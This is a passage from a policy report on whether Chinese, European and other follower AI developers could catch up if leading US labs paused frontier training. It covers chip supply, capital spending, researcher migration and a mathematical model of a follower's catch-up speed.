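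Other estimates broadly agree. Feith's paper for the Hudson Institute cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2% as much compute as the United States in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that projects Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That fits Epoch's numbers only for chips with Chinese HBM, where the gap in 2026 is nearly 200 to 1.

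Some forecasts look much better for China because they measure market share. TrendForce (2026) expects domestic chips to take almost 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, and the bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028. That share can rise because Nvidia sells less in China, even if the country ends up with fewer good chips. Chinese developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will for several years.

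American and Chinese policy could change China's supply of computing power faster than Chinese factories can. The United States has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The Institute for Progress says Nvidia had made 250,000 of them for China, equal to three Horingers. Beijing has in effect blocked the imports to help Chinese chipmakers, but many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in at any time. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many would also roughly double China's current supply, as estimated by ChinaTalk.

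China's own AI chip production could be much larger by 2030. In Epoch's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers expand their HBM production about 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

If the leading US labs kept going, China would fall further behind in compute for the rest of the decade. But if they halted for a long time, the compute needed to match the frontier would stop growing. Even without foreign memory, Huawei is expected to produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, more than the 800,000 that the larger run would need. China could then, without American hardware, reach the level where the US labs had stopped, provided that the chips went to one developer and worked nearly as well as Nvidia's.

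## How much Chinese and European firms can spend

China's largest technology companies have enough money to build several frontier-scale clusters, but they can't buy enough good chips. A US slowdown might bring them more customers and investors, though the extra money would help little until they could get more chips. European developers can buy the chips but have far less money.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

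*Capital spending* is what a company pays for lasting assets, which here are mostly data centres and chips. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Meta, which is a follower, plans to spend about twice as much as ByteDance, the biggest spender in China.

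The table separates money already spent from plans, and one-year budgets from multi-year pledges. It converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

| Company or programme | Spent in 2025 | Spent so far in 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Multi-year pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion | Over $515 billion (January–September) | $720–740 billion | – |
| ByteDance | Under $35 billion | – | Up to $70 billion | – |
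| Alibaba | $10 billion (April–September only) | $18 billion (April–September) | – | Over $53 billion in three years |
| Tencent | $12 billion | $25 billion (January–September) | – | – |
| China's Big Fund III (chipmaking) | – | – | – | $47.5 billion |
| EU fund for AI gigafactories | – | – | – | €20 billion |
| Schwarz Group (Germany) | – | – | – | €11 billion |

The American total for 2025 comes from Tom's Hardware. Tencent's figures come from its results, as reported in The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. Alibaba's 2026 figure comes from its results, as reported by 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The ByteDance figure is the least certain because the company is privately owned, and The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026) reports only that it was considering spending as much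 as $70 billion, more than double its 2025 total.

If ByteDance spends that much, Tencent repeats its third-quarter spending and Alibaba keeps up its recent pace, the three companies will spend about $140 billion in 2026, about a fifth of the American total. If ByteDance spends only half as much, the share will be closer to a seventh. Rhodium Group found that US companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Chinese companies may therefore have narrowed the gap in 2026, although Rhodium counts only data centres and the company totals include other assets.

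Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Alibaba's spending in the September quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier, and the company listed more expensive chip components among the reasons, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), so its computing capacity must have grown more slowly than its spending.

Capital spending also leaves out some of the computing power that companies pay for in advance. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent spent 69.1 billion yuan more than it took in during the third quarter, but would have had 16.9 billion yuan left over without its prepayments for compute. Those prepayments must have totaled 86 billion yuan, slightly more than the company's capital spending that quarter. Tencent therefore spent much more on AI than the table suggests, though some of the prepayments will cover later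 quarters.

Big Fund III, the Chinese state's current chip fund, is hard to compare with these budgets because it invests in semiconductor companies over many years and does not buy data centres. It may increase the supply of chips later in the decade, but it does not provide any developer with a computing cluster now.

The European sums are small, and most have only been pledged. The European Commission announced its €20 billion fund for gigafactories in February 2025, as part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, largely from private investors. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, has pledged €11 billion for a data centre in eastern Germany that will serve its cloud customers. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about as much as the four American companies plan to spend each day in 2026.

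### What Stanford's investment figures leave out

A widely quoted comparison shows a much larger gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1 (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*).

These figures leave out state funds and what established companies spend from profits and loans. That distorts the comparison because China's AI industry depends more on such money. In the first nine months of 2026, Tencent's capital spending alone was twice China's total private investment for 2025. Big Fund III is almost four times that total, although it will spend the money over several years.

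The Stanford figures are more informative about independent developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which have no profitable parent company and need outside investors. Even these developers can raise large sums. Z.ai began a $5 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds in 2026, according to ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). That is two fifths of the total Stanford counted for China in the previous year.

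The big companies can probably keep spending at this rate for a few years, but not easily. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate it would earn about $40 billion for the year, $30 billion less than the largest budget it was considering. It has arranged a loan almost exactly the size of that gap. Alibaba expects to spend more than it takes in until the second half of 2028.

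American companies are also stretching their finances. Fitzgerald points out that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous year, 70% less than a year earlier.

### How many clusters a Chinese budget buys

If a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's current chips costs about $50 billion, including buildings, power equipment and hardware, ByteDance's $70 billion would buy 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 946 megawatts. At the same density, 1.4 gigawatts would hold about 1.8 million.

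A frontier training run needs between 160,000 and 800,000 H100e for 90 days. One year of ByteDance's spending could buy 11 clusters of 160,000 H100e or two of 800,000. Alibaba and Tencent, at about $35 billion each, could each buy one of the larger clusters. Even Z.ai's $5 billion would pay for about 130,000 H100e, nearly enough for the smaller cluster.

But Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's current chips, and Chinese chips cost more for the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site cost about $6 billion. If that figure covers the 81,000 H100e the site had in August, each H100e cost about $75,000. Under the $50 billion assumption, an H100e of Nvidia's newest hardware costs about $39,000, roughly half as much.

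At Horinger's price, $70 billion would buy about 930,000 H100e, still enough for one of the larger clusters. However, Epoch expects Huawei to produce only 880,000 H100e in 2026. ByteDance could afford all of them by itself, and Alibaba, Tencent and many others want the same chips. China's largest companies are therefore limited by the supply of chips rather than by money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that computing power was the main reason for China's gap with the United States.

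China's cheaper construction doesn't make up for expensive chips. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If Chinese companies had the same split and built data centres for half the price, their total cost would fall by less than a fifth.

Cheap electricity saves even less. A gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price advantage of three cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $260 million a year, or about 0.5% of the cost of building the site. China benefits more from having plenty of power available. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity it keeps beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%. American developers often have to wait for power, so Chinese companies could fill data centres faster if they had the chips.

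### The share that goes to research

A company can use only part of its capital budget to train models, because it also needs most of the new hardware to earn money. In the third quarter, Amazon put $51 billion of its $79 billion in capital spending into its cloud business, which serves outside customers. The rest went to other businesses, such as warehouses and deliveries.

Chinese companies face the same demands. Tencent said its compute prepayments were for improving its own models, running its AI agent WorkBuddy, and serving cloud customers. WorkBuddy alone has more than 10 million daily users, who together use over 100 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day.

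Alibaba's accounts give a rough idea of how much it spends on model development. The division that develops its models, which also runs its consumer and office apps, had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion, so its costs were about 15 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion. Alibaba's capital spending that quarter was $7.5 billion. These figures suggest that much of Alibaba's new equipment serves customers other than this division, though they are not directly comparable because the division's costs include salaries and older hardware.

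If the leaders halted, a follower could move computing power from customers to research. Its research would have more chips right away, but the lost revenue would leave less money for its next cluster and for research over the following years.

### Why customers and investors might move to followers

Customers can switch AI models much more easily than they can replace hardware, and many already use several at once. Rhodium Group reports that companies have cut the cost of running models by as much as 90% by sending simple tasks to cheap Chinese models and difficult ones to American models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by making models from Z.ai and Moonshot the default for its engineers.

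A slowdown at the leading US labs would make cheaper Chinese models more attractive. Companies pay more for American models mainly because those models are better at hard tasks. If the US labs halted and a Chinese developer caught up, American models would still cost more, but companies would have much less reason to pay the difference.

Some foreign customers also worry that the United States could cut them off. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users days after its launch, when export controls were imposed because a way around its safeguards had been found. Customers can't lose access this way to an open-weight model they have already downloaded. A slowdown enforced by the US government might make customers even more reluctant to rely on American suppliers.

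Banks and investors have been willing to fund Chinese AI. ByteDance asked banks for $20 billion in 2026 and received offers of more than $30 billion. It will pay 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, less than the 0.85 points on its previous foreign loan. Alibaba sold about $10 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI infrastructure. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that his team had reduced its exposure to American technology and considered China the "big winner" of the technology war.

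### Why the money might not follow

During a slowdown, customers could keep using existing American models, and the leading labs could use more of their compute to make those models faster and cheaper. Followers would gain customers only as their models became competitive, which would take months. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost US labs some revenue but doubts that this revenue would necessarily go to Chinese labs.

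Chinese developers also earn little from many of the people who use their models. Anyone can run an open-weight model on an American cloud, and under the more permissive licences the developer gets nothing. Some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. This could bring in more money, but it would make the models less attractive.

Selling access directly would pay better, but Chinese cloud companies have almost no share of the AI market abroad. JPMorgan estimates that Alibaba earns less than 10% of its cloud revenue from AI services overseas, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. Alibaba's whole cloud business took in about $9 billion in the September quarter, compared with $33 billion for Microsoft's Azure. Washington could also use sanctions to discourage American companies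 from adopting Chinese models, and would have a stronger motive to do so if US labs had slowed.

A Chinese company's greatest obstacle is that it can't quickly turn new money into computing power. Under the US Commerce Department's November rule on chips rented abroad, suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 0.5% of the smaller frontier cluster. Nvidia has also stopped shipping its older Hopper chips to China.

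Alibaba's response shows how a lack of chips can hold back a company with money. Three days after the rule came out, chief executive Eddie Wu said Alibaba might cut its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres and its overall investment plan. Until then, it had been spending at nearly twice the pace of its three-year pledge. Wu expects cloud revenue to grow 30 to 45% in the next financial year, down from 53% in the latest quarter, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*.

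Investors reacted in the same way. By the time of the rule, Alibaba's market value had fallen to $216 billion, less than half its value just over a year earlier, when investors expected it to lead Chinese AI. Weak consumer spending and heavy investment also contributed to the fall. But the episode suggests that investors would hesitate to give Chinese companies much more money for chips they can't get.

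A slowdown also wouldn't free much American money at first. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion in future purchases. Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Many of these contracts run for years, so the leading labs and their suppliers would still receive the hardware and have to pay for it.

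Any money that became available would not have to go to another AI developer. Investors were already uneasy about the amounts involved. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October after its results. Some shareholders might welcome a slowdown because it would let companies spend less. Those who still wanted to bet on AI progress could choose second-tier American developers, which can buy Nvidia chips freely, unless a law slowed those developers too.

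### How the length of a slowdown matters

More money would make little difference to Chinese developers in a slowdown of a few months, but a longer slowdown would give them time to spend it on increasing the supply of chips. Alibaba expects its chip unit, T-Head, to provide most of its additional AI computing power after 2027 and plans to invest heavily in expanding production, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). New investors and customers could help pay for that expansion. But T-Head and Huawei would still depend on China's limited production of advanced processors and memory, which will take several years to increase, even with more money.

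European developers would benefit from new money sooner, because the United States lets them buy Nvidia's best chips. Under the $50 billion assumption, the smaller frontier cluster costs about $6 billion and the larger one about $31 billion. Mistral would need roughly three times its 2025 fundraising for the smaller cluster and 16 times for the larger. The gigafactory fund, divided among five sites, would give each €4 billion, enough for only about half of its planned chips. Private investors would have to provide the rest.

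Investors who wanted a developer outside the United States and China would have few alternatives to Mistral, so a long American slowdown could bring it much more money than it has raised so far. Even then, Mistral would have to build a cluster and close a large gap in capability. If the US government wanted the slowdown to apply in Europe too, it could also stop Mistral by restricting chip sales there.

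## Where the researchers are and where they would go

China already has enough AI researchers to run a frontier programme, and it trains nearly all of them itself. It has far fewer people who have worked on the largest American training runs, and some of those people could move there if US labs slowed. As long as the leading US labs kept employing their staff, most would probably stay or move to another American company. If the labs dismissed researchers, more of them would go abroad.

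### How many people do frontier research

Nobody publishes a count of these researchers, but the number is small. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors between them, according to a June 2026 study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training. If eight more companies elsewhere can, and all of these companies have as many researchers as DeepSeek, the world total is about 7,000. The leading US labs are larger than DeepSeek, so the real figure is probably higher.

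Broader counts vary widely. ifeng cites counts of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, almost 16 times ifeng's US figure, because it uses a much looser definition.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is the newest study of where top researchers work. It covers people who had a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in machine learning, and whose education and employment Ma and Yang could trace. The table compares their results with those for the 2022 conference, using figures from 세계일보's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

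| | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 3,153 of 9,617 | 10,280 of 25,677 |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from the United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| First degree from China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Chinese graduates who work in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Chinese graduates who work in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |

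The number of researchers in the sample working in the United States rose from about 1,460 in 2022 to 3,514 in 2025, while the number in China grew almost fivefold. In China, 97% of the researchers took their first degree in the country where they now work, compared with 34% in the United States.

These figures are a better measure of the supply of trained people than of who can build a frontier model. In 2022 Google employed more of the authors than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google was seventh and the other nine were universities. OpenAI and Anthropic appear on neither list, although they have set most of the recent records on Epoch's index. The leading labs publish little of their best work, so a conference sample misses many of the people most relevant to this question. The previous edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker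 2.0* (2023), also found that far more of the top 2% of researchers worked in the United States than in any other country. China may have caught up less among that group than in the sample as a whole.

### How much American labs depend on Chinese researchers

Carnegie's figures imply that about 36% of the researchers working in the United States earned their first degree in China, slightly more than earned it in America. The share with Chinese first degrees has risen by about four percentage points since 2022, even though a smaller fraction of Chinese graduates now go to the United States.

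The evidence for individual labs is thinner. According to ifeng, The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while a leaked list suggested that half of the first team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. These figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts degrees and the other origins. Still, enough people at these labs have personal ties to China that their choices could matter to a follower there.

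In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates, worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere.

Younger researchers are more willing to return to China. Among Chinese researchers with a foreign graduate degree, the share who returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to an Economist analysis reported by The Business Times. More young researchers also never leave. 이 reports in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* that, according to a careers adviser at Tsinghua University, the share of its engineering graduates applying for American doctorates had fallen from about 50% before the pandemic to about 20%.

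A widely quoted ratio that seems to show the opposite does not count Chinese researchers who return from the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one person has made the reverse move. Carnegie defines a researcher's origin by first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate who spends ten years at Google and then joins ByteDance counts as a Chinese researcher working in China and does not appear as a move. The ratio shows only that very few people with American first degrees work in China.

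### The 89% fall in researchers moving to the United States

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, but the underlying chart measures net flow, or arrivals minus departures. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. The fall could have come from more departures, fewer arrivals or both, and the United States was still gaining people.

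Stanford's data come from Zeki, a company that tracks talent only outside China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the US and China. They do suggest that leading US labs can count less on newcomers from the rest of the world. Carnegie's study may not show this yet, because many of the foreign researchers in it chose to come to the US years ago, before the recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts.

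### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese developer can get with mostly local staff. Johnston and Zegart found career records for 271 of the 356 DeepSeek authors, and 145 of these (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China.

Of the 31 people at DeepSeek's core, who appear on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The 80 researchers with American experience were also the most cited group. DeepSeek had a large domestic workforce, but foreign training may have mattered more to its success than the 53.5% figure suggests.

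### What a researcher takes along

A researcher who changes jobs takes knowledge that nobody has written down. Published papers describe methods that worked but often omit details a rival would need to repeat them, such as the exact mixture of training data or the order of training stages. A Stanford Review opinion piece about Chinese researchers who trained in America calls this unwritten knowledge "the tacit art of doing research".

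Knowing what failed is just as useful, because labs rarely publish their failures. Suppose one idea in ten works and each takes a week to test. A team needs ten weeks on average to find a good one. A new colleague who can rule out half of the bad ideas cuts that to five and a half weeks. This helps a developer with few chips the most, because every failed experiment takes up time on them.

Large training runs also require judgement that people can learn only by taking part in them. Chips break down, and training can become unstable in ways that did not appear in smaller tests. Someone has to decide whether to continue, change the settings or go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A wrong decision can waste weeks of computing time on a whole cluster.

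This knowledge normally goes out of date within a year or two as methods change. If the leading labs halted, it would stay current longer, because the training methods a departing researcher remembered would still be the best anyone knew.

Researchers who leave a lab can't legally take its code, data or unreleased models, and the lab now uses some of those models to do part of its research. They also lose access to its chips. And each of them knows only part of the process, since hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model.

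A lab can have an idea without having the resources to use it. Sihao Huang, a policy researcher at RAND, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a start-up from Tsinghua had published a design very similar to the one behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora. He said the start-up worked on images first because video needed more computing power, and that it lacked the infrastructure and data OpenAI had built up over several generations of image models.

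When researchers who have already worked together move to the same lab, they can rebuild more of their old research programme than the same number of strangers could. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which develops its AI models, in the year to late 2026, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. They included an infrastructure specialist and the heads of two visual AI teams.

### What past moves have achieved

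Meta's hiring drive in 2025 is the best evidence of what a company can gain by paying for top researchers. Zuckerberg offered pay packages of $100 million, according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, and Meta's new lab soon had a model close behind the leaders'. But Meta already had plenty of money and enormous data centres. It lacked a working research programme, which experienced people could supply. A follower short of chips should expect less from the same recruits.

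Founders who leave the leading labs have had mixed results. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which took about three years to overtake GPT-4. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind and co-founded Mistral in 2023, and Mistral is still far behind. Both companies started with people who knew how to train large models. Anthropic probably did better largely because it raised far more money and could get far more computing power.

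Chinese companies have recruited some very senior people. Wu Yonghui, who spent 17 years at Google and helped develop Gemini, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to lead basic research at Seed. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent that December and took charge of its language models and the computing infrastructure behind them. Zhou Hao, who worked on several versions of Gemini, moved to Alibaba in early 2026.

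Moves by researchers from the United States to China are becoming more common. Three headhunters told the Financial Times that they had helped about 30 researchers make the move in the 12 months to April 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the year before. The total must be larger, since these figures cover only three recruiters.

These hires have had no clear effect on the models so far. The Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in 2026 were mostly from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, not from the big companies that hired these researchers. Yet Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is a returnee who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta before he set up the company in 2023. One returnee can therefore matter a great deal, though it may take years.

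Returnees would add little to the number of researchers in China, so any large effect would have to come from what they know. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten researchers in a hundred went to China over six years, which is less than 2% a year. Carnegie's sample includes about 1,250 Chinese graduates who work in the United States. If a slowdown made them leave for China at five times that rate, about 100 would go each year, adding 2.5% to the 4,174 researchers already there.

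### Staying, or joining another American company

Most researchers would find it easiest to stay at their labs during a slowdown. They would keep their pay and colleagues, and could work on safety or on making existing models cheaper and more useful. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve compute for published safety research would give many of them worthwhile work. The main reason to leave would be frustration, especially among people who joined to build the world's most capable models.

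If second-tier US developers were free to continue, they would be the most attractive alternative for researchers. SpaceX and Meta have very large clusters, and Meta has already shown that it will pay heavily for talent. A researcher could often change employer without moving house. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff are based, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take files or disclose confidential methods, but it is hard to stop them from using their general experience. A law that slowed every US company would remove most of the reason to switch to another one.

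Start-ups offer more freedom and a chance of great wealth, but founders would struggle to get enough chips. A group that left a leading lab might therefore end up working with a larger company.

### Europe and the Gulf

Europe has many capable researchers but has trouble keeping them. In Carnegie's sample, 6.9% of researchers work in continental Europe and 3.0% in Britain, and only 60% of those who studied in Europe still work there. Europe's standing as a place to do research has also fallen. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group of institutions.

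Some Europeans at American labs might welcome a reason to go home, and European companies could recruit experienced people from Google DeepMind's large London office. British courts, unlike Californian ones, can enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, so some of the London staff might have to wait before joining a competitor. The bigger obstacle is that Europe has few places where these researchers could train a frontier model.

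The Gulf states can offer money and new data centres, but they have few researchers for a newcomer to work with. Stanford counts about 3,400 AI authors and inventors in Saudi Arabia and 3,100 in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 34,000 in Britain. Both Gulf countries gained slightly more such people than they lost in 2025. A Gulf developer would have to recruit almost its whole team from abroad.

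### China

Chinese companies can match American salaries for many researchers, and living costs in China are lower. But they pay the very top researchers much less than American companies do. ChinaTechNews puts the best packages at 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million a year, a small fraction of what Meta offered.

Chinese companies can compete for researchers in other ways. ByteDance and Tencent gave Wu and Yao control of whole research organisations, and Wu reports directly to ByteDance's chief executive. The investor Kevin Xu thinks a job at DeepSeek now does as much for a career as one at OpenAI, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*. Family and feeling unwelcome in America also matter to many people.

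China attracts very few researchers who have no ties to the country. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offers them generous grants. Even so, only 118 people in Carnegie's sample had studied elsewhere and then gone to work in China, while 2,300 had done the same in the United States.

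A researcher who returned to China might also have trouble leaving again. In 2026 the authorities stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta wanted to buy, from going abroad. They later tightened restrictions on some other AI researchers and entrepreneurs, and on their families. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that new rules allow exit bans lasting months or years for people who breach China's export controls in ways that threaten its technological security. That risk is a serious deterrent for a researcher who expects an American slowdown to last only a year or two.

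American law is a weaker barrier. Trade secret law punishes theft, and export controls can apply to technical knowledge as well as goods, but neither generally prevents a Chinese citizen from going home and working for an AI company. The US government could write stricter rules as part of a slowdown, though some people might respond by leaving before the rules took effect.

Chinese developers' shortage of chips would deter many of the same people. A researcher who left a US lab because it had stopped running large experiments might find that a Chinese lab could not run them either.

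### Whether the labs keep their staff

When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta is based. His clients include some of the largest Chinese technology companies, and he looks for Chinese-born employees of Meta, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. Recruiters like him would do the same if a slowdown led to layoffs at the leading labs.

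Dismissal would affect foreign staff most. Workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. They could normally move to another American company, but if a law had slowed the whole industry, few companies would be hiring for the same work. Some Chinese researchers who would have preferred to stay would have to go home.

The labs have good reasons to avoid this. During the pauses of 2026, OpenAI moved resources to safety, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed its main training run. Both still had customers and would have needed their researchers again when full training resumed. In a slowdown of several years, falling revenue or impatient shareholders could make it harder to keep people whose main skill was training larger models. A government that wanted such a slowdown to hold could pay for safety research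 to keep them employed, or require labs to retain them as a condition of any antitrust waiver.

### What the employees' letter suggests

In the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, more than 1,200 signers asked for tools that could slow their own work. This is some evidence that many researchers would not leave just to work faster elsewhere.

The statement is weaker evidence about the people who did not sign it, who probably include those most likely to leave for a faster competitor. Signers also risked little, because the statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and some might still accept a very large offer from Meta or go home to China if they lost their jobs. Even a few dozen experienced recruits could make a difference to a follower that already had the chips, since only 31 people worked on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers.

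## How a follower's speed changes once the leader slows

If the leading US labs halted, Chinese developers would probably catch up within about a year and then advance more slowly than the leaders had, because they would have no stronger models to copy. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. In one economic model, a follower's own research proceeds at 13% of the leaders' pace, while estimates based on computing power range from a quarter to a half. An American follower with as many chips as the leaders might barely slow down.

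### Two sources of progress

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's speed into diffusion and own research, which is the progress it would make with no leader ahead of it:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here *a* is the follower's progress from its own research, in points per month, *G* is the capability gap in points, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

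Diffusion helps a developer more the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. A developer that is far behind can take most of its methods from published work, and training on a stronger model's answers will improve its own model on almost any task. A developer that has nearly caught up already knows most of what the leader knows, and the leader's model beats its own only on a few hard tasks.

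While the leader keeps advancing, the gap stays open and the leader's advances keep diffusing to followers. A follower that does little research of its own can then match the leader's pace for years, staying a fixed distance behind.

### What happens after a halt

Once the leader halts, own research removes a fixed number of points from the gap each month, and diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. If the gap at the halt is G₀, the gap after *t* months is:

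G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to draw level:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

The number *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves a formula that depends only on *u*:

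catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, *u* is zero and the ratio is 1, so the follower makes up a six-month lag in six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader. At *u* = 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to make up.

The table applies the formula to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The follower starts six months behind a frontier that had been rising 14 points a year, a gap of 7 points.

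| Months since the halt | Gap left (points) | Diffusion (points a month) | Own research (points a month) | Total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. It then sets the frontier, but by that point it is advancing at a fifth of the leaders' old pace, so an improvement that took them one month takes the follower five.

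### Why a leader that only slows can stay ahead

In Gan's model, a leader that slowed to half its pace might keep its lead, because the follower slows down as it gets closer. A follower with a fixed speed would eventually overtake it. If the leader moves at ν (nu) points a month, the gap settles at (ν − *a*)/δ. Just behind the leader, the follower gains almost nothing from diffusion and moves at about *a*, so it never overtakes a leader moving at least that fast.

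In the example above, a leader at half its old pace gains 0.58 points a month, well above the follower's 0.24. The gap shrinks from 7 points and levels off near 2.6. This leaves the leader with a smaller safety margin, because if it later had to halt completely, the follower would draw level in just under seven months instead of 12.

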